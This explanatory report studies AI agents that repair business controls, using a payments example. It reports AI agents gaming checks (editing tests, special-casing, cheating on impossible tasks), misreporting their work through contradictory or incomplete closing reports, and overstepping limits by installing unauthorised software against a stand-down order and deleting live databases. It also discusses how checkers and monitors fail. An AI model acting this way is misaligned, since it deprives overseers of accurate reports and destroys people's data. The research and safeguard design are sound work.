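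*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a similar result for performance fixes by coding agents. It examined 472 fixes that changed tests and found that three removed any. Removing a test can be legitimate, so those three may not have been attempts to avoid a check.

Still, agents have frequent opportunities to weaken checks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' code changes added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other changes. Of the agents' changes to tests, 36% added mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, compared with 26% of other changes to tests. Mocks are normal and useful, but a test that replaces the payment system with a mock cannot show that the real system refuses a payment.

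During training, Anthropic looked for a related behaviour, in which a model earns a reward by using answers or hidden tests obtained from outside the task. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in doing this in about 0.06% of its attempts at the tasks, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. The models tried far more often than they succeeded. On tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, a classifier flagged them for trying in roughly 20–28% of episodes. The low success rates therefore reflect the models' environment as well as their behaviour.

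### When the agent cannot restore the control

A repair agent will occasionally face a nearly impossible task. Suppose a software update has removed the second-approval setting for one type of payment, and the agent has instructions to work until no alerts remain. The agent cannot restore the control, but it can either report this to a person or clear the alert by narrowing the detection rule.

Such cases could matter even if they are rare. If the agent attempts 1,000 repairs a year, 2% of them are impossible, and it weakens the check in 20% of those, the company will have four broken controls that appear repaired. The 20% is the rate at which Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding problems despite being told not to, and the other two numbers are assumptions. The four would be hard to spot because the weakened checks would no longer flag them.

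Clear instructions can considerably reduce the risk in at least some models. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any flawed test instead of just asking it to pass. The same change lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to only 33%. Wording mattered much less on the larger projects, where a looser instruction raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

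Giving the agent a way to hand over the task worked better on the large projects. When agents could flag a problem for a person and end the job, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. "Could not repair" should therefore be an acceptable result for the repair agent. Scoring the agent only on closed findings would discourage it from reporting that result.

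Restricting access prevents cheating more dependably than instructions do, but only the kinds of cheating that the restriction covers. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only stopped agents from passing by editing them and reduced legitimate performance only a little. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, which mainly altered the tests, but it did not stop special-casing. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at legitimate tasks.

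In the payments example, read-only access to the detection rules would stop the agent from raising the alert threshold to $25,000. But if the agent knows that the check will always be a $12,000 test payment to the same supplier, it could pass by restoring the second approval for that supplier alone. Someone else should therefore choose the test payments and vary them.

The agent may also exceed its authority while trying to finish an impossible job. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test with difficult or impossible tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. For a repair agent, going beyond the target could mean changing a second payment system because it could not fix the first.

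### The agent's account of its repair

A company that relies on the agent's closing note also needs the note to be accurate. In training tasks that several Claude models shared, Anthropic used a classifier to find episodes where a model's final report clearly contradicted its actions. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, down from 0.59% for Opus 4.6. The classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively in its runs, although it had no tools for running code.

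Omissions seem to be much more common than false statements. Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the solution was already somewhere in the files, and 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. Using the solution may be sensible, but someone reading the model's report would wrongly conclude that the model had worked it out. A closing note on the 40 payments could likewise contain only true statements but omit that the agent never opened the previous month's payments.

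An honest note can also describe a test that was too narrow. Luo and colleagues repaired a benchmark task whose protected answers were accessible to agents. The original exploit failed when they repeated it, so the repair seemed to work. But a copy of the protected material remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. After they removed the copy, no later attempt reached the material.

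That was one task, and few experiments of any kind have followed an agent through a long repair of a business system. But the same gap could easily arise with payment controls. The agent's test payment repeats the failure it already knows about, an ordinary payment going out on one approval. That test would not show whether recurring payments, or payments from a second bank account, still go out on one approval. To find out, the company could ask someone who has not seen the repair to try to get a large payment through with one approval by any route.

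## Experiments on adding a second AI checker

A second AI checker usually catches some of the errors the first agent misses. Experiments support giving the checker a fresh context, its own evidence and no power to change the work. They give much weaker support to the common advice to use another company's model.

A company can separate a checker from the agent in four ways:

| What is separate | Meaning | In the payments example |
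|---|---|---|
| Context | The checker starts a new session without the agent's conversation | A new session reviews the 37 cleared payments |
| Model | The checker runs on a different model | One company's model clears the payments and another's reviews them |
| Evidence | The checker uses information that the agent did not | The checker reads the suppliers' statements of account |
| Permissions | The checker cannot change the work, and the agent cannot change the check | The checker has read-only access to the payment system |

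A conflict matrix covers only permissions.

### The chance that both checkers miss the same error

The number of bad payments that get past both checkers depends on each checker's error rate and on how often their errors coincide. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for this. The paper considers only false claims, such as "this payment is harmless" when the payment is a duplicate, and measures how often both checkers accept one.

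Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages, p₁ and p₂, are the two checkers' error rates. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both checkers accept the claim, so its average is the chance of a shared miss. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which means that the chance of a shared miss is p₁p₂ plus the covariance. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore:

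P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

With both error rates at 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. The table uses two correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

| First checker's error rate | Second checker's error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
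| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |

At a correlation of 0.36, the second checker rejects 90% of all false claims but only 58% of those that the first one accepted, so both checkers accept 4.2% of false claims. Using a second checker from another model family lowers that share to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving the second checker's error rate lowers it further, to 2.9%. A checker from another family that errs twice as often raises it to 5.1%. A company that picks a checker because it comes from a different family could easily end up with one this inaccurate.

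### Pairing different model families

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false statements. They used a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

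This is partly because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared misses, and partly because two families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. When the researchers left them out, the second probe gave 8.4% for both kinds of pairing. The first probe still showed a gain of about one point, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn far more by testing a particular pair on its own cases than by checking who made the models.

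These models judged fixed statements, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may coincide more often when one model judges another's work.

Measuring shared misses normally requires knowing the right answers. As a partial substitute, the researchers suggest giving each checker a claim and its opposite separately. A checker that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so the share of pairs on which both checkers do this is a minimum for their shared misses. A company could ask whether each invoice "has already been paid" and, separately, whether it "has not been paid before". But this would not expose two checkers that consistently believe the $14,800 duplicate is new, and a well-trained model's mistakes are probably more often consistent than inconsistent.

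Researchers had noticed the problem before agents were common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models on one multiple-choice leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

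The pattern has persisted in newer models, including ones with different designs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Both kinds graded essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. More expensive models from the same vendors made the same errors too. However, an error here meant disagreement with human graders, who may have followed unwritten conventions, so some of the shared errors could be reasonable readings of the same instructions.

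### Fresh contexts

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) provides the best evidence that a fresh context improves testing. Sion and April registered their two main hypotheses before running the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small software services from written specifications and wrote its own tests for them. A new session of the same model then wrote another set of tests, first from the specification alone and then with read-only access to the code. Sion and April compared the two sets by running them on versions of the services containing 46 planted faults.

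The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the fresh session's tests caught 95.4%. The fresh session did better on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. Most of the difference came from two of the three services. On the third, both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, but it failed to test some of the things it had got right. One service, for example, used a key to prevent duplicate payments. The builder correctly tied the key to the user but never tested that it was. A version that tied the key to the login session passed all the builder's tests, even though it let a user who logged in again pay twice.

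The fresh session had other advantages. It spent extra effort on testing, and the researchers showed it up to six faulty variants of the program that its tests had missed, so that it could add more tests. But a session that saw only the specification, not the code, still caught 90.6% of the planted faults. This is encouraging for a company that wants someone to test a repaired control from the policy it should enforce, without reading the agent's repair.

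*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted 150 errors in them. Song gave each review an F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The same model scored 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% when it did so in the original conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second round of review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly below the fresh session.

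Song's comparison is weak evidence against fresh contexts. The reviewer in the original conversation had seen the request for the work and the fresh reviewer had not, so the two differed in more than context. The records of the Claude sessions also lacked the model's raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. The experiments on self-attribution bias are more informative because the model saw the same action in both settings.

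### Different models

Sion and April also had GPT-5.5 do the verifier's job. It caught 85.1% of the planted faults, no more than the builder's own tests. The Claude verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none. This was only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at the task, but the result shows that a different developer's model can be the poorer choice.

Song found that a mixed pair of reviews caught more errors than two Claude reviews, but the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 on its own. On the 29 pieces for which all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is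 not a significant difference.

The two models found partly different errors. Of the 85 errors the pair found, both models found 35. If their findings had been statistically independent, the pair would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%, so some errors were probably hard for both. Results also varied between runs, with three rounds of fresh Claude reviews finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The 56.7% figure includes the best of these rounds. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0%, below Claude's review of its own work.

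*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as both writers and reviewers of code. The models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution and wrote the final version without running any code.

| Writer | Solved without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
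| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's solutions added 18 points, but GPT-5.5's review of Claude's solutions lost nearly nine, repairing three solutions and breaking 13. GPT-5.5 still added 13 points when it reviewed its own solutions. The reviewer's ability relative to the writer's explains these results better than whether the two are different models.

### Checking without editing

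The losses happened because the reviewer could replace correct solutions. Sion and April argue that a verifier should demonstrate defects but not fix them, since a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder. They also argue that the builder's software should not start, configure or stop the verifier. For a repair agent, this would rule out a coordinator that can reword the checker's instructions.

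*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that started in a fresh context and could run its own checks in the coding agent's workspace, but only the coding agent could revise the work. The paper compared this design with reminders and with automatic requests to recheck the work before finishing. The experiments used seven coding models on two sets of tasks, one from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and one from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs.

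| Design | Average gain on Terminal-Bench | Average gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify, given at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 points | −1.1 to 3.9 points |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 points | −0.3 to 3.6 points |
| Self-checking before finishing | 0.7 to 6.0 points | −0.5 to 6.2 points |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points |

The best self-checking design did nearly as well as the critic on SWE-bench Verified. But it worked by rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish, and designs that do this cost 48–76% more than no checking. The critic designs added 13–25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified.

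The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model, even when it reviewed more expensive ones. This seems to conflict with the damage that GPT-5.5 did to Claude's solutions. A likely explanation is that a critic with access to the program can show the agent a failing case, which the agent can reproduce before changing anything. In one task, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original did not. The agent confirmed the difference and corrected it. If the critic had been mistaken, the agent could have kept its version.

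That explanation is untested because Zhang and colleagues did not run the same critic with editing rights. They also did not compare the critic with a fresh session of each agent's own model, so their results cannot separate the effect of context from the effect of using a different model.

The researchers varied what the critic saw. On Terminal-Bench, a critic that worked from the task requirements added 9.5 points when it could also read the full record of the agent's work, and 6.9 when it saw only the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, it added 3.9 points with the full record and 6.6 with only the changes. Reading the full record made the critic 29–43% more expensive, so the researchers recommend giving it the requirements and the changes by default. Further reviews helped less and less. On Terminal-Bench, a second round of review raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.6%, and two more rounds raised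 it only to 66.1%.

Software limits on editing also need testing. Xu and Chen explicitly asked read-only reviewers to change files in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026). OpenAI's Codex tried in all five trials, but every attempt failed. Claude had no tools for writing files and changed none.

The pilot with real reviews was small. A reviewer from another company examined 20 answers to questions about a codebase and raised at least one important point on eight of them (40%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 64%). Another AI model decided which points were important. The pilot did not include a comparison with a fresh session of the same model.

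Xu and Chen's more useful lesson is that a review can fail without anyone noticing. Their software had counted a review as complete if the reviewer returned a clean verdict, even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the answer. It also counted reviews in which the reviewing program crashed after giving a verdict. Xu and Chen had to set aside 25 observations from a follow-up study because they had not recorded which reviews crashed. In the payments example, a checker that received one page of a 40-page file could approve all 37 payments, and the register would show a completed review.

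Faulty software can also create false alarms. Sion and April found that their system could not run one common kind of test and recorded each one as a failure. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. They noticed it partly because the builder rejected the resulting complaints and explained why. If any failed test had automatically stopped a release, the same-model verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 even after they fixed the defect.

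### Mistakes that survive the agent's own tests

The least encouraging results involve mistakes that agents had made naturally and failed to notice. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten coding models work through series of requests on real open-source projects. They then selected 109 wrong implementations by each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed every implementation, producing 21,800 reviews. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code, and they could write and run tests.

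Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Each model judged both halves of a pair correctly in only 4–19% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, rejecting about 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones.

If the same rates applied to the 37 payments that the repair agent cleared, Opus 5.5 would flag about three of them, with a 23% chance of including the $14,800 duplicate. Choosing three at random would include it 8% of the time, so the review has some value. GPT-6 Astra, which rejected about 60% of wrong implementations and 58% of correct ones, would flag about 22 payments and have a 60% chance of including the duplicate. Choosing 22 at random would do about as well, but a company that looked only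 at how many bad payments each reviewer caught would still prefer GPT-6 Astra.

These rates may be too pessimistic for payments. Cuadron and Gupta counted an implementation as correct only if it passed hidden tests based on the original developers' own. An AI model wrote the specifications from those tests, and in earlier trials two capable models had failed to solve about one specification in five. Three models later approved every specification, but some may still have left out details that the tests required, and a reviewer could not have noticed the resulting errors.

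### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Errors | Could the reviewer run code? | What the reviewer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sion and April | Planted | Researchers ran its tests | Tests |
| Song | Planted | Mainly read | A list of errors |
| Xiang and colleagues | Natural | No | A final program |
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural | Yes | Findings for the agent to act on |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Natural, in work the agent had submitted as finished | Yes | Accept or reject |

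Each planted fault in the experiment by Sion and April was a single edit that broke a clear requirement in the specification, so a careful reader could test for it. A natural mistake often begins with a misunderstanding, which a reviewer who reads the same ambiguous sentence may share. The mistakes in BOBA were harder still to find, because the agents had usually tested their work before submitting it, which would have removed many of the obvious ones.

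Running tests does not solve this, since somebody has to know the right result. In BOBA, the reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, but they failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2–13% of the pairs, depending on the reviewer. The repair agent's test payment has the same limitation if the checker shares the agent's idea of what the control should cover.

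The critic that Zhang and colleagues tested was successful, but this conflicts with BOBA less than it first appears. Without a critic, the agents failed about 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The critic raised the success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 points, a net reduction in failures of between a seventh and a fifth. That is worth a modest increase in cost, but most of the failures remained.

### Which kinds of separation have support

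The strongest support is for checks that use separate evidence. When hidden tests showed that a request had failed, Cuadron and Gupta sent the agent one message saying that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The models repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests at the next request without the message and 28–60% with it. The average share of 20-request projects that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%. In further study of two models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. However, the share of projects in which a working feature broke along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

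False alarms from the outside check did little harm. When the researchers wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most two points, because the agents nearly always left the work in a passing state. This result may not hold for payments, where a false alarm could lead an agent to reverse a payment that the company owed.

The hidden tests contained information that neither the agent nor an AI reviewer had, just as the supplier's statement would in the case of the duplicate invoice. None of these experiments directly compared a weak reviewer that has this kind of information with a strong one that lacks it.

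There is also good evidence for using a fresh context. It improved test writing in the experiment by Sion and April, removed most of the self-attribution bias in the earlier experiments, and usually requires few extra resources. The evidence for separate permissions is more indirect. The critic without editing rights did well, and a reviewer that could rewrite programs broke 13 correct ones, but no experiment changed only the permissions.

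The evidence for using a different model as the checker is the least consistent, though it sometimes helps. In BOBA, Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of those by other models, even though it was not told who had written them. The three OpenAI models showed a larger gap, accepting 68–82% of their own wrong implementations and 37–52% of other models'. But they also rejected far more of the other models' correct work, so much of the gap came from a tendency to reject other models' work whether or not it was correct. A company choosing between two checkers should therefore test both on past payments that include known duplicates, and count the sound payments each one flags as well as the duplicates it finds.

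## Incidents, approvals and delay in live operations

In live operations, an agent has real access, the people who should review its work are busy, and a fault can keep doing damage while they decide what to do. Published incidents support a separate check on an agent's repairs. In one of them, however, the checker left its own repair unfinished. Data from a popular coding tool also suggest that people approve most of an agent's requests with little review.

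### An overseer that repaired what it found

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes how an AI agent at a University of Cincinnati research lab installed 107 software components that nobody had authorised. It was the primary agent of the six that the lab ran. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the daily work and had unrestricted command-line access. An oversight agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed that work in a separate context.

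Six hours earlier, the head of the lab had asked both agents about a new developer tool. The primary agent recommended installing it immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it, and the head agreed to wait. The oversight agent then sent an order to stand down, which the primary agent acknowledged.

Later that day the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool and asked the primary agent for insights. It replied that the lab's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The head answered "continué", meaning "go on". The agent treated this as approval and began installing in the same turn. When the installer prompted for confirmation, the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the prompt. This added the 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's 17 original ones. The agent then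 installed a package system-wide and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system refused. After 12 minutes the head noticed and told it to stop.

The lab had nominally separated the decision to install software from the installation, but the order to stand down was only a message, and the agent that received it could still install anything. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce such refusals, as a policy gate would.

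About 18 hours after the incident, the oversight agent found the machine-wide package during a routine review and removed it. It missed the 107 new directories and the damage to the registry. Both remained until a forensic review three days after the incident.

Separation helped with detection. The primary agent had sent the oversight agent a note saying that the installation had failed because a component was missing. The note implied that there was nothing to remove, but the oversight agent examined the machine instead of relying on it. Cuadros and Maiga credit the oversight agent's different model, its separate context and the delay before the review, but one case cannot show which of these mattered. Listing the installed packages was enough to reveal the extra one, so a new session of Gemini would probably have found it too.

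The repair went less well. Once the oversight agent started removing things, it became a detect-and-repair agent itself. It found a problem, judged how far the damage went and fixed that much. Nobody checked the result for more than two days. The damage it missed was easy to see, since the directory of components had grown from 17 entries to 124. In the payments example, a checker could similarly find the $14,800 duplicate, reverse it and close the file while a second duplicate remained.

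Cuadros and Maiga do not say who carried out the forensic review. It may have succeeded because it covered more of the system rather than because a new reviewer did it. They recommend that every review after an incident compare the files and the registry with their earlier state. This comparison would have exposed the remaining damage whichever agent made it.

The lab placed few restrictions on its primary agent and gave it conflicting instructions to ask first when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. Cuadros, who built the system, also took part in the incident. The logs recorded nothing comparable in the previous two weeks, but that is too short a period to estimate how often such incidents happen.

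### Repairs that destroyed live data

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its live database was deleted on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The agent came across mismatched credentials and tried to fix them by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

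The agent had detected a fault, judged its cause, approved its own remedy and carried it out. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The primary agent in Cincinnati first called its installation a technical failure and later, under questioning, a violation of orders. But a wrong guess about the volume would explain the deletion.

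Crane contacted Railway, the hosting company, within ten minutes. The next day, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

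The two companies disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, and says that Railway did not warn him it could also delete data and offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. On either account, the agent had much wider permissions than its owner believed, as was also the case in OpenCode's planning mode.

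Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were. This safeguard is attractive because it requires no advance approval but gives somebody else two days to notice and undo the deletion.

In another case, a person was watching the agent but did not stop it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the software engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how he lost the systems behind an online course platform in February 2026. He used Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems and records what it has built in a "state file". He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create everything again.

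Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process. He asked his agent, Claude Code, to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then wrote that it would delete the resources through Terraform because this would be cleaner. Grigorev read this, thought it sounded logical and let the agent continue. The Terraform command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups.

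Grigorev discovered the loss when he opened the site and found it down. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blamed himself and told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

He still approved commands, at least informally, but he approved this one without knowing which state file it would use. The agent's reasoning was sound for the file he had in mind. A second agent that read only the explanation would probably have approved the command too, but a list of the resources the command would delete would have exposed the mistake.

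### Wrong reports about the damage

An agent that has caused damage may also misjudge it. In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when database queries came back empty.

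Lemkin himself discovered that Replit's agent had deleted his production database. The agent told him the deletion could not be reversed, but he tried the rollback function and it worked. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he also accused the agent of covering up faults with invented data and false reports, and of misreporting the results of a test. The agent had therefore made the change, tested its own work and described the results to the only person who could overrule it.

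The agent's wrong advice about recovery may have come from missing information rather than deception. SaaStr noted that the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. A separate person or agent with that documentation could have corrected the advice. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have given up on data he could restore in minutes.

Replit was also using one database for previews, testing and live operation at the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The company responded by separating the test and live databases and by building a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data even if the same agent had kept every function.

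Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that an agent that has lost track of the real state of a system may be unfit to repair it. In one of his examples, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. The agent checked the original folder, found it empty as expected, and declared this stage complete, although the folder would also have been empty if all the files were gone.

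The agent's test payment has the same weakness if it is the only check. The agent expects the system to refuse the payment once it has restored the second approval, but the system would also refuse it if the repair had accidentally blocked all payments over $10,000.

Vanlightly recommends versioned data, read-only backups and logs of every operation, so that a person or another system can undo damage caused by an agent without relying on that agent. His argument is based on a few striking failures, which do not show that agents are usually poor at fixing their own mistakes. Agents often have exact information about what they changed, which is an advantage in fixing it.

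### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the agent was trying to fix | Functions it performed | Who noticed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati lab | Systems that it considered brittle | Detect, judge, approve, repair, record | The head of the lab, and later the oversight agent |
| PocketOS | Mismatched credentials | Detect, judge, approve, repair | The founder |
| Course platform | Duplicate cloud resources | Detect, judge, repair | The owner |
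| Replit | Empty query results, by its own account | Detect, judge, approve, repair, verify, record | The user |

In three of the four cases the agent approved its own action, although in Cincinnati it wrote, and may have believed, that it had permission. None of the agents reported the harm before a person noticed it. None of these repairs was urgent, and waiting an hour for a second opinion would have done almost no harm. The mismatched credentials were in a test system, the duplicate resources were costing a little money, and the lab had already decided that it could do without the tool.

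A fifth case is disputed. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its Kiro coding agent make changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon describes the event as extremely limited and says it affected only a tool that customers use to view their costs. GeekWire reported that the company blames a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and said on its blog that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

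Both explanations could be true, since an agent needs excessive access before it can carry out a drastic repair. Although Amazon denied that AI had caused the problem, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a form of separation of duties.

People discovered these cases because something obviously stopped working or someone happened to be watching. A wrongly cleared invoice causes no outage, and a company that never discovers it cannot report it. Public incident reports therefore probably under-represent the errors of judgement that matter most in the payments example.

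The reports also leave out successes. An engineer whose agent correctly removes some duplicate resources has little reason to write about it. The four incidents could have occurred among 10,000 unsupervised repairs or 100 million, and a company would want to treat those situations very differently. The reports don't compare agents with people, who also delete live databases by mistake. As with the famous frauds, a company therefore cannot work out from the incidents how many repairs it would have to delay to prevent one failure.

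### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of expensive delay involved ordinary trading software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended share orders in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

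Knight had written new code for the system that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old, unused function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on, so when orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran the old function. It kept sending orders because Knight had moved the code that told it when to stop, and had not retested the function since.

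Knight traded more than 397 million shares in response to 212 customer orders. This left it with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, an average of roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the installation. The SEC concluded that a double-check could have identified the missed server and prevented the losses. The check would have happened before the market opened, when an hour's delay would have done very little harm.

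Once trading started, however, the lack of time led to a worse mistake. Knight's staff detected that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This spread the fault, because those servers then began to run the old function as well.

A second opinion might have prevented that repair, but a ten-minute review would have cost about $100 million on average if the orders had continued. Disconnecting the system from the market would have been better than either a hurried repair or a slow review, because it required no diagnosis and Knight could have reconnected the system later. The SEC criticised the company for having neither a procedure to halt the system when it behaved abnormally nor clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it.

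The Knight case therefore supports stopping harm quickly and requiring a second check on changes to the system, but not giving one agent the power to do everything quickly. An agent with full access might have disconnected the system within seconds, or it might have made the same mistake as the staff, removing the new code from the seven servers, but faster.

Detection alone was not enough either. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Nobody had acted on them when the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An agent that monitored these emails and had permission to stop the system, even without permission to change the code, would have had almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss.

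Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### How much a delay costs

Errors build up much more slowly in the payments example than they did at Knight. Four of the 40 payments over six days were bad, counting the missed duplicate. If the company makes payments for eight hours a day, that is one bad payment every 12 hours of operation. During an hour's wait for someone to approve the restored setting, the company would make less than one payment on average, and any such payment would probably be sound.

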